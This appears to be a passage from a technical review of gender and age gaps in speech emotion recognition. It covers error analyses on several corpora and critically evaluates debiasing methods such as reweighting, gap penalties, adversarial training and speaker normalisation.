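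$$e = -\bigl[y \log \hat y + (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\bigr]$$

They then trained a second, much smaller model to predict these errors from the speaker's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, and from 100 numbers from the encoder's vector. They coded men as 1 and women as −1, and people aged 20 to 35 as 1 and everyone else as −1. Each trait's score is its weight in the small model, so a positive score means larger errors for men or for people aged 20 to 35.

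| Emotion | Sex, HuBERT | Sex, WavLM | Age, HuBERT | Age, WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 | −0.037 | −0.046 |
| Happiness | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 | 0.071 | 0.059 |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 | 0.040 | 0.053 |

The largest scores are for happiness, where both systems make bigger errors on men. Because men and women are coded 1 and −1, WavLM's score of 0.180 corresponds to a difference of 0.36 in average error. For example, the error on a happy recording would differ by about this much if the system gave the correct answer a probability of 0.56 for a man and 0.80 for a woman. Errors are larger for women on four of the six emotions, but those scores are smaller. The sum of all six scores shows a slight disadvantage for men with both encoders.

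This mostly agrees with *Emo-bias*, where the systems trained on CREMA-D scored about 9 points higher on women's happiness and slightly higher on men's neutral speech. Sadness is a clear exception, since F1 was about 8 points higher for women in *Emo-bias*, but Ogunnubi and colleagues found larger errors for women. One reason may be that the labels differed. *Emo-bias* used the emotions that listeners heard, while Ogunnubi and colleagues seem to have used the ones the actors intended, because they describe the emotions as evenly distributed.

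The age scores are smaller, and for every emotion except fear they indicate larger errors for people aged 20 to 35. They are weak evidence about older people, since only six of CREMA-D's 91 actors are 60 or over. The comparison is mostly between young and middle-aged adults.

Several features of the method make the scores hard to interpret. Ogunnubi and colleagues describe the small model as linear in one place and as a network with a hidden layer in another, but a single weight per trait has a clear meaning only in a linear model. The encoder's vector also contains information about the speaker's sex, so the 100 numbers taken from it could account for part of the sex difference and leave less for the trait to explain. They report no margins of error, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.03 differs from zero.

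Ogunnubi and colleagues also split the recordings at random within each emotion, with 5,953 for training and 1,489 for testing, and do not mention keeping speakers separate. Each actor made about 80 recordings, so a random split would put roughly 65 of them in training and 16 in the test. The system would then be tested almost entirely on speakers it had trained on, and the gaps for new speakers could be larger, smaller or reversed.

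In BiMotion, the benchmark for age transfer, the model trained on all groups still scored 9 points lower on older English speakers than on younger ones, but older people supplied only about 5% of the English recordings.

### Podcasts and voice messages

On MSP-Podcast, whether systems perform better for women or men depends on what they predict. Wagner and colleagues compared the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for women and men using seven pretrained encoders. Nearly all were slightly worse for women on arousal and dominance, while most were better for women on valence, where the gaps were larger. On IEMOCAP, nearly all were slightly better for women on arousal and dominance. The Whisper-based system in *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* reached an unweighted average recall (UAR) above 75% for 7.1% of men and 2.7% of women on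 MSP-Podcast, but its training data contained more men.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that the models are fair to men and women as groups but not to every individual. Among 19 speakers with more than 200 recordings each, arousal and dominance scores were similar for most, but two speakers had low scores with every model. If one such speaker is a woman and the test set has few other women, her scores alone can create a gender gap.

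Like F1, CCC can differ between groups even when the system's errors are the same size. Suppose the predictions equal the true ratings plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20 for women and 0.15 for men, CCC is 0.78 for women and 0.67 for men. Part of the valence gap might therefore exist only because women's ratings vary more. Researchers could check this by also reporting the average error for each group.

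*EMOVOME* (Gómez-Zaragozá, del Amor and colleagues, 2024) studied emotion in everyday speech, using 999 Spanish WhatsApp voice messages that 50 women and 50 men had already sent to their contacts. Three non-experts rated every message, and each of two clinical psychologists rated half. The systems used frozen encoders with a linear classifier to sort messages into three levels of valence or arousal. None of the 20 test speakers appeared in the training data.

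The gender gap changed with the choice of raters:

| Labels from | Valence gap | Arousal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | About 10 points, favouring men | About 10 points, favouring men |
| Non-experts | 4.6 points, favouring men | 1.9 points, favouring women |
| Both combined | 0.3 points | 1.4 points |

Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of rater gave the fairest results, but their test set is too small to be sure. With about 190 messages, the standard error of a gap between men and women is around 7 points, even before allowing for several messages from each person, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. The best encoder and features also differed between sets of labels, so the raters were not the only thing that changed.

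Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues ran the same comparison on two acted corpora, where the results are even less reliable. UAR for emotion categories was 29.7 points higher for women on RAVDESS, with five test speakers, and 5.9 points higher for men on IEMOCAP, with two. They note that so few speakers do not allow firm conclusions. EMOVOME would also suit a test of age, since its speakers are spread equally over four age bands from 18 to 55, but the researchers report only gender gaps.

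### Do listeners judge men and women differently?

If listeners hear the same expression differently in a man's and a woman's voice, the emotion labels they assign are biased, and accuracy measured against those labels cannot detect the bias. Slaughter and colleagues cite a psychological experiment in which people associated women's voices with pleasantness more than men's, with an average effect of 0.31. They also cite an experiment that used pictures and found a larger effect, 0.49, in favour of young people over old. Neither experiment asked people to label emotions, so the results show that people have these associations but not how much the associations affect the labels.

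CREMA-D offers more direct evidence because its actors all performed the same sentences in the same six emotions, so any difference in the labels must come from the performances or the listeners. *EMO-Debias*, by Lin and colleagues, gives label counts for one test set, limited to recordings on which more than half of the listeners agreed. Among these, listeners heard no particular emotion in 68% of the men's recordings and 50% of the women's, and sadness in 2% of the men's and 7% of the women's.

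Women may have acted more expressively, or listeners may be more likely to hear emotion in a woman's voice. The counts fit both explanations and cover only about an eighth of the corpus. Either could lead a system trained on these labels to predict "neutral" more often for men. Either would also raise F1 for neutral speech in men and for happiness and sadness in women, which is the pattern *Emo-bias* reports.

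Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing only the apparent gender of a voice. They would shift the pitch and formants of each recording, keep the timing and the relative rise and fall of the pitch, and ask different listeners to label the two versions. If listeners labeled the same sentence "angry" more often when it sounded male, the difference would come from the listeners. Altered speech can sound unnatural, but researchers could reduce that problem by altering both versions by a similar amount.

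### Audio language models

Audio language models take speech as input and answer questions about it in text, so people can ask them to name an emotion without training a classifier. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on dialogue in three languages and found average gender gaps of 1.9 to 5.6 points when the models were given speech alone. It reports the size of each gap but not which gender the models did worse on. The model with the smallest gap was also the worst at recognising emotion, as was true of the frequency-band baseline in *Emo-bias*.

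*AHELM* (2025), a broader benchmark of audio language models, compares performance on male and female speakers for transcription, not emotion recognition. On one set of recordings, most models showed no significant difference, and the few that did were better on women's speech. On another, several of Google's Gemini models made fewer errors on men's speech. As with emotion, a gap measured on one corpus may not hold on another. Newer models have replaced many of those in both studies, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

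## Methods for narrowing the gap

Researchers have tried to narrow gender and age gaps by giving some recordings more weight in training, by penalising differences between groups, and by hiding the speaker's gender or identity from the classifier. They have almost always tested these methods on systems trained on both men and women. There is therefore very little evidence on whether the methods reduce the drop in performance when a system is trained on one group and tested on another.

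### Reweighting and downsampling

Reweighting needs a gender label for every training recording. It gives more weight to whichever gender is rare for a given emotion. If $n_c$ recordings have emotion $c$, and $n_{c,g}$ of them come from gender $g$, each of those gets the weight

$$w_{c,g} = \frac{n_c}{n_{c,g}}$$

The skewed MSP-Podcast training set has 3,357 angry recordings of men and 167 of women. Each recording of a man gets a weight of 1.05 and each recording of a woman gets 21.1, so men and women contribute equally to what the system learns about anger.

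Downsampling instead discards recordings until each emotion has as many from men as from women. In the same training set, this leaves 334 of the 3,524 angry recordings and 22 of the 246 that express disgust. Worst-group training keeps all the recordings but trains at each step on the gender with the higher loss. An adjusted version adds a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups. This keeps training from neglecting a small group once the system has memorised its few recordings.

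*EMO-Debias* (Lin et al.) compared 13 methods on training data with a gender skew of 1:20. The table shows some of the results with WavLM. The recall gap is the typical difference between men's and women's recall. The parity gap measures how much the distribution of predicted emotions differs between men and women, regardless of the correct answers.

| Method | MSP-Podcast macro-F1 | Recall gap | Parity gap | CREMA-D macro-F1 | Recall gap | Parity gap |
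|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Worst-group, adjusted | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Learning from failure | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial training | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

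Lin and colleagues consider reweighting the most effective method that uses gender labels, with a macro-F1 comparable to the baseline. This holds on CREMA-D, but on MSP-Podcast reweighting lowered macro-F1 from 0.43 to 0.37. Training on equal numbers of men and women gave the same recall gap as reweighting on that corpus, 0.08, with a macro-F1 of 0.41. Giving existing recordings more weight is therefore an imperfect substitute for adding new ones. For example, one of the CREMA-D training sets has only two sad recordings of men, each with a weight of 30, and a system could easily learn those two recordings instead of how sad men generally sound.

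The learning-from-failure method needs no gender labels. It trains a second model to pick up easy patterns, then gives more weight to the recordings that the second model gets wrong. With WavLM, it barely changed the gaps, and no method without gender labels got the recall gap on MSP-Podcast below 0.18. With the multilingual encoder XLS-R, the best method without gender labels lowered that gap from 0.18 to 0.13, while reweighting lowered it to 0.07.

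Reweighting cannot help a gender that is absent from the training data, because $n_{c,g}$ is then zero and there is nothing to weight.

### Groups inferred from the voice

Many corpora have no demographic labels. In *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, Lin, Chou and Lee tried to infer the groups from the recordings themselves. In one version, an existing classifier guessed each speaker's gender, with 94.4% accuracy on CREMA-D. In the other, they passed each recording through ECAPA-TDNN, a network trained to recognise speakers, and sorted the resulting vectors into clusters with the k-means algorithm. They then used the guessed genders or the clusters as group labels for reweighting, downsampling and both kinds of worst-group training. The training data again had a gender skew of about 1:20, and these are the averages over the four methods:

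| Source of the group labels | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Recall gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.651 | 0.824 | 0.278 | 0.103 |
| True gender | 0.623 | 0.803 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Gender classifier | 0.623 | 0.813 | 0.198 | 0.073 |
| 16 voice clusters | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.222 | 0.098 |

Lin, Chou and Lee report that the cluster version improves fairness by more than 4.6% and reduces performance by less than 3.6%. These figures refer to the parity gap, which fell by 4.61%, and accuracy, which fell by 3.55%. The recall gap shrank by 20%, but macro-F1 fell by 4.76%, slightly more than the parity gap.

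The averages also combine methods with very different results. Reweighting by cluster lowered macro-F1 by about 1%, to 0.642, and reduced the recall gap to 0.237. Downsampling by cluster lowered macro-F1 to 0.561, because splitting the data 16 ways leaves very few recordings to keep. A developer without gender labels could therefore expect a better result than the average by reweighting.

The same clusters also helped somewhat with age and race gaps, although the system received no information about either trait. For speakers aged 20–35, 36–49 and 50–75, the recall gap shrank by 12.75% on average and the parity gap by 0.56%. For white, African American and Asian speakers, the recall gap shrank by 16.67%, but the parity gap grew by 1.35%. With 32 clusters instead of 16, the parity gap for age grew by 7.5%. The age result applies mostly to middle age because CREMA-D has few older actors.

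Random guessing gave smaller gaps than any of these methods (0.060 for recall and 0.015 for parity), but its macro-F1 was only 0.360.

### Penalising the gap

Another approach is to measure the gap during training and add it to the loss. Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues, in *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition* (2019), tried this on an early version of MSP-Podcast. Women supplied 18% of the training recordings and 67% of the test recordings. The model predicted arousal from standard spectral measurements, without a self-supervised encoder. The loss was

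$$L = L_P + \alpha\bigl(|r_{\text{low}}^{m} - r_{\text{low}}^{f}| + |r_{\text{high}}^{m} - r_{\text{high}}^{f}|\bigr)$$

where $L_P$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $r$ is recall for low or high arousal in men ($m$) and women ($f$). The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the gap matters. The table also includes their adversarial method, described below. Negative differences mean that women's results were worse.

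| Training | CCC | Women's CCC minus men's | Women's recall minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.684 | −0.234 | −0.067 |
| Recall penalty | 0.661 | −0.171 | −0.016 |
| Adversarial | 0.518 | +0.072 | +0.038 |

The penalty nearly closed the recall gap and only slightly reduced accuracy, but the gap in the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) stayed large. The recall column shows the sum of the signed differences for low and high arousal, so a disadvantage on one can cancel an advantage on the other.

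The penalty may not have helped women. If the overall CCC is treated as an average of the two groups' scores, which is inexact and gives only rough estimates, women's CCC stayed at about 0.61 while men's fell from 0.84 to 0.78. This can happen because lowering the better group's score shrinks the difference between the groups, and so the penalty, as much as raising the other group's score by the same amount.

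#### Speech language models

Pang and colleagues applied a similar penalty to Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. They first built a benchmark from MELD-ST, a set of English dialogue with matching speech in Japanese and German, labelled with seven emotions. MELD-ST has speaker labels but no gender labels, so they assigned genders by hand from the video, audio and cast lists. The benchmark has 29,252 recordings, split almost evenly between men and women.

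At each training step, they calculate the average loss for men and for women in each language. If $L_{\ell,F}$ and $L_{\ell,M}$ are these losses for language $\ell$, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{emotion}} + \lambda\Bigl(\max_{\ell}\,|L_{\ell,F} - L_{\ell,M}|\Bigr)^2$$

The penalty uses the language with the largest gap, so a big gap in Japanese cannot hide behind small ones in English and German. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises whenever the gap on a validation set exceeds a tolerance of 0.02. Pang and colleagues also tried fixed weights. These are the results with speech alone, where the gap is the average of the gender gaps in recall, false alarms, F1 and accuracy:

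| Version | Weighted F1 | Average gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.9 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 47.5 | 5.0 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 32.7 | 3.7 |
| Fixed weight of 5 | 31.0 | 2.8 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 29.7 | 2.5 |
| Adaptive weight | 51.4 | 4.3 |

Stronger fixed penalties halved the gap but lowered F1 from 47.5 to 29.7. Even the weakest of these penalties made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. The gap narrowed mainly because the models recognised emotion poorly in everyone.

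The adaptive penalty looks much better, with a higher F1 than ordinary fine-tuning and a somewhat smaller gap overall. The recall gap fell from 11.3 to 6.4 points, but the gaps in F1 and accuracy grew. When the model also received a transcript, the average gap was slightly larger with the adaptive penalty (3.5 points) than without it (3.4).

The adaptive penalty may also have done very little. Pang and colleagues tried a version that did not square the gap, and with speech alone it gave identical results on all seven measures. Either one row of their table duplicates the other, or $\lambda$ stayed so close to zero that the shape of the penalty did not matter. In the second case, the gain in F1 would have come from chance differences between training runs, and they describe only one random seed.

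### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to stop a model from revealing the speaker's gender. It adds a second classifier, the adversary, that learns to guess gender from what the emotion model produces, while the emotion model learns to make the adversary fail. Gorrostieta and colleagues brought the idea to gender gaps in emotion recognition. If $L_A$ is the adversary's loss, $\theta$ its weights, $W$ the emotion model's weights and $\eta$ the size of a training step, the two updates are

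$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_A$$

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla_W L_P - \alpha\,\nabla_W L_A\bigr)$$

The first update makes the adversary better at guessing gender. The minus sign before $\alpha$ in the second update is the gradient reversal, which moves the emotion model in the direction that makes the adversary worse. Gorrostieta and colleagues also subtract the part of $\nabla_W L_P$ that lies along $\nabla_W L_A$, because otherwise a step that improves the emotion predictions could also help the adversary.

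Their adversary receives the model's arousal prediction and whether the true arousal is low or high. It needs the true label because women in the data may really sound agitated more often than men. If so, even a perfect prediction would give some clue to the speaker's gender, and the model should not be penalized for that. Most later versions give the adversary the model's internal vectors instead.

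Gorrostieta and colleagues found that adversarial training reversed the CCC gap but lowered overall CCC from 0.684 to 0.518. On the same rough assumption as before, women's score fell from 0.61 to 0.54 and men's from 0.84 to 0.47. Training was also unstable, and changing only the random seed gave widely different results. They preferred the simple recall penalty.

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues found that adversarial training almost eliminated the parity gap, but on CREMA-D the recall gap grew from 0.28 to 0.64 and the F1 gap from 0.12 to 0.66. They argue that speech often carries several related emotions at once, and that removing gender information disrupts the relationships among them.

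That would not explain why overall macro-F1 hardly changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. If the overall score were midway between the two genders' scores, a gap of 0.66 would put the typical F1 at 0.97 for one gender and 0.31 for the other. Adversarial training would be unlikely to make a system nearly perfect for either gender. The same pattern appears with a second encoder and several adversaries, so it did not come from a single unlucky run, but it might come from an error in how the study calculated the gaps for these methods. Lin and colleagues note that earlier work, in which each recording had one emotion, consistently found adversarial training effective.

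### Speaker normalisation

Researchers can try to remove the speaker's whole identity instead of only gender. The simplest method rescales each speaker's features, but this requires other recordings of that person. In *Speaker Normalization for Self-Supervised Speech Emotion Recognition*, Gat, Aronowitz and colleagues (2022) trained the encoder to discard identity using gradient reversal, so the finished system needs no other recordings of a new speaker.

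Training alternates between two datasets. On IEMOCAP, the encoder and the classifier head learn to recognise emotion in the usual way. On VoxCeleb, which has over 100,000 recordings of 1,251 speakers, a second head learns to identify the speaker, and the encoder's weights $w$ move the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{id}}}{\partial w}$$

where $\ell_{\text{id}}$ is the speaker identification loss and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The emotion data need no speaker labels for this step, and the speaker data need no emotion labels. In a cheaper version, the speaker step changes only a small extra layer between the encoder and the heads.

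With HuBERT Large, emotion recognition accuracy on new IEMOCAP speakers rose from 71.9% to 74.2%, or to 73.9% with the version that needs less computation. With the smaller HuBERT, it rose from 68.9% to 69.9%. The accuracy of a classifier trained to identify speakers from the encoder's vectors fell from 60.7% to 45.9%. Random guessing among the 1,251 speakers would be right less than 0.1% of the time, so the vectors still contained a lot of information about who was speaking.

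The gain may not have come from removing speaker identity. Accuracy rose even more, from 78.3% to 81.0%, when the training and test sets shared speakers, even though recognising familiar voices should help in that test. The extra task may have helped for a more general reason, such as making the encoder less likely to overfit a small corpus.

Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, argue that gradient reversal has the wrong target. It rewards any failure to identify the speaker, including consistently mistaking one person for another, which still keeps the two voices apart. They replaced it with a loss that is lowest when the speaker classifier gives every training speaker the same probability:

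$$L = \lambda L_{\text{emotion}} - (1-\lambda)\,H, \qquad H = -\sum_k P(k \mid x)\log P(k \mid x)$$

Here $P(k \mid x)$ is the probability that recording $x$ comes from speaker $k$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all the probabilities are equal. On IEMOCAP with wav2vec 2.0, unweighted accuracy was 56.5% with no suppression, 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with the entropy loss.

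Another set of results in the same study makes the gain look much smaller. Choi and colleagues list scores for ten rounds of testing and report averages of 62.7% with the entropy loss and 59.2% with no suppression. But the ten entropy-loss scores average 59.6%, which would leave an advantage of only 0.3 points.

Neither study reports separate scores for men and women, so it is unknown whether speaker normalisation narrows the gender gap. It could raise both groups' scores equally.

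### From English podcasts to Mandarin ones

A system that treats men and women equally in one language may not do so in another. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee trained systems on the English corpus MSP-Podcast, adapted them to the Mandarin corpus BIIC-Podcast, and tested them on both. The systems used wav2vec 2.0 features and made a separate yes-or-no decision for each of four emotions. The parity gap here is the difference between the shares of men's and women's recordings in which a system detects an emotion.

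Ordinary methods of adapting to a new language left large gaps between men and women on Mandarin, and which group scored higher depended on the method. For anger, one method gave an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 57.7% for men and 70.4% for women, while another gave 63.7% for men and 47.9% for women.

Upadhyay and colleagues then added reweighting, based on the English data, to the method that had done best. The parity gap for anger fell from 0.380 to 0.159 on English. They report no improvement on Mandarin, but in their figures the gap fell from 0.534 to 0.321. Some of the benefit therefore appears to have carried over, although the Mandarin gap was still about twice as large as the English one.

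Their proposed method, combined fairness adaptation, uses speech from both corpora. It first trains the emotion classifier on English, then mixes English and Mandarin recordings and adds two terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{emotion}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{similarity}} - 0.5\,L_{\text{gender}}$$

The last term is gradient reversal against a gender classifier. The similarity term pulls recordings of the same gender together, regardless of language, and pushes recordings of different genders apart. This requires gender labels for the Mandarin training data, but not for the people who later use the system.

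The table compares the new method's parity gaps on Mandarin with those of the reweighted system. The UAR columns compare the new method with the same system without any fairness method.

| Emotion | Parity gap, reweighting | Parity gap, combined | UAR, no fairness method | UAR, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.391 | 0.205 | 74.5% | 73.0% |
| Happiness | 0.412 | 0.223 | 74.9% | 72.4% |
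| Anger | 0.363 | 0.260 | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| Sadness | 0.398 | 0.236 | 72.4% | 70.8% |

For anger, the parity gap fell 28%, from 0.363 to 0.260. The 0.363 comes from the table in which Upadhyay and colleagues compare reweighting with their own method. Their earlier table, which compares existing methods, gives 0.321 for the same system, which would make the reduction only 19%. They do not explain why the two tables differ.

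The loss in accuracy seems small, at 1.2 to 2.5 points of UAR, but these figures are also puzzling because the overall UAR for every emotion is higher than the UAR for either men or women. With the combined method, for example, anger has an overall UAR of 75.3%, but 68.2% for men and 70.1% for women. This can happen if an emotion is much more common in one gender, but it is odd for it to happen with all four emotions.

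The two added terms also work against each other, since one is meant to hide gender and the other pushes men's and women's recordings apart. The similarity term still helped, as the Mandarin parity gap for anger was 0.322 without it.

The final vectors probably still encode gender. Upadhyay and colleagues present them as gender-neutral because a gender classifier applied to the vectors for anger was right only 36% of the time on English and 35% on Mandarin. But with two roughly equal groups, guessing would be right about half the time, and reversing the classifier's answers would make it right 64% of the time on English and 65% on Mandarin. Choi and colleagues describe this weakness of gradient reversal, in which the classifier is wrong so consistently that its errors still reveal the correct label.

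### Groups missing from the training data

None of these methods was tested on a group absent from its training data. Gat and colleagues and Choi and colleagues tested on new speakers but trained on both men and women. Upadhyay and colleagues tested across languages, but both corpora included both genders. Lin and colleagues came closest, with a 1:40 gender skew, but every emotion still had some recordings from each gender.

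Reweighting and gap penalties need emotion labels from both groups, so they cannot work when one group has none. Gradient reversal could, because only the adversary needs speech from the group without labels. A developer with emotion labels for men alone could train the emotion classifier on men and the adversary on speech without emotion labels from both genders. The method of Gat and colleagues already uses separate data for the two tasks, so it would suit a test of this approach.

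Speech recognition offers a more direct result. *Unsupervised Speech Domain Adaptation Based on Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) trained recognisers on one gender and tested them on the other, then used neural networks to convert speech from one gender's voice to the other's. These are the word error rates with the better of two conversion methods, CycleGAN:

| Direction | Within-group baseline | Cross-group, no conversion | Cross-group, with conversion |
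|---|---|---|---|
| Female to male | 20.3% | 35.9% | 26.0% |
| Male to female | 20.8% | 29.8% | 20.8% |

Voice conversion removed about two thirds of the performance drop relative to the target baseline when going from female to male speech, and all of it in the other direction. Emotion recognition would be a harder test. Words can still be recognised in a converted voice that sounds flat, but such a voice would lack the changes in pitch and voice quality that an emotion recogniser depends on.

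The best-supported way to narrow the age gap is still to add some speech from the missing age group to the training data, as in BiMotion. However, in the French recordings by Fournier and colleagues, training on both age groups worked no better than training on the target group alone.

### Does hiding gender also hide emotion?

Since a system needs some idea of a speaker's usual pitch to interpret it, hiding gender might make emotion harder to recognise.

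Several older studies support this objection. *Gender-dependent emotion recognition based on HMMs and SPHMMs* (2018) found that separate recognisers for men and women averaged 85.6%, against 77.2% for one without gender information. Kim, Englebienne and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Speech Emotion Recognition "in the wild" using Aggregated Corpora*, trained networks to recognise gender as well as emotion, which encourages them to keep gender information. Emotion recognition improved both within and across corpora. *Multi-Task Semi-Supervised Adversarial Autoencoding for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2019) got its best emotion scores by adding both gender and speaker recognition.

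Work on privacy also suggests that emotion and speaker identity are hard to separate. *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (2024) found that a simple model could tell new speakers apart using the vectors of a network trained only to classify four emotions. *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?* (2025) investigates why systems that disguise a voice by separating identity from the rest of the speech tend to lose emotion.

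Speaker and gender information can make emotion recognition worse. *Speaker-invariant Affective Representation Learning via Adversarial Training* (2019) removed speaker information and improved emotion recognition on two corpora. *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Multi-Task Learning and Dynamic Feature Fusion* (2025) found that adding gender recognition as the only extra task made emotion recognition worse, but adding gender, speaker and word recognition together gave the best result.

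Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2019), in *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition*, tested the removal of gender most directly. They placed a gradient reversal layer between the shared features and a gender classifier, and trained on four corpora, including MuSE, a set of monologues about emotional topics. The table gives UAR for three levels of arousal and valence, using audio alone:

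| Corpus | Arousal, ordinary | Arousal, gender hidden | Valence, ordinary | Valence, gender hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | 63% | 60% | 51% | 48% |
| MSP-Podcast | 70% | 69% | 56% | 56% |
| IEMOCAP | 67% | 69% | 60% | 61% |
| MuSE | 63% | 60% | 48% | 46% |

Five of the eight scores fell, two rose and one did not change. Scores fell by an average of about one point, and Jaiswal and Mower Provost conclude that there is generally no significant effect. But the drop can still affect mainly one group. On MSP-IMPROV, the arousal score fell from 62% to 57% for women and from 65% to 64% for men.

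This test probably understates how much removing gender information harms emotion recognition, because the researchers had already rescaled the audio features for each speaker. That rescaling makes many of the adjustments for which a system would otherwise need to know the speaker's gender. They also removed the gender information only partly. A new classifier trained on the arousal vectors could still identify gender with a UAR of 55% to 57%, down from 65% to 70%.

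The effect of removing gender information depends largely on where a method removes it. Measuring pitch in semitones from the speaker's own average removes most of the difference between men and women but keeps the variation that conveys emotion. Similarly, an encoder could use gender in its early layers to interpret pitch and then discard it before the final vector. An adversary attached to the final vector allows this, but voice conversion and anonymisation prevent it because they change the sound before it reaches the emotion recogniser. A frozen encoder cannot learn to do this either, so the objection to removing gender information should apply more strongly to frozen encoders.

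None of these studies compared a network trained to recognise gender with one trained to hide it, using the same encoder, data and amount of tuning. Both approaches have raised emotion recognition scores, so some of the benefit may come from adding a second task, whether or not its gradient is reversed.
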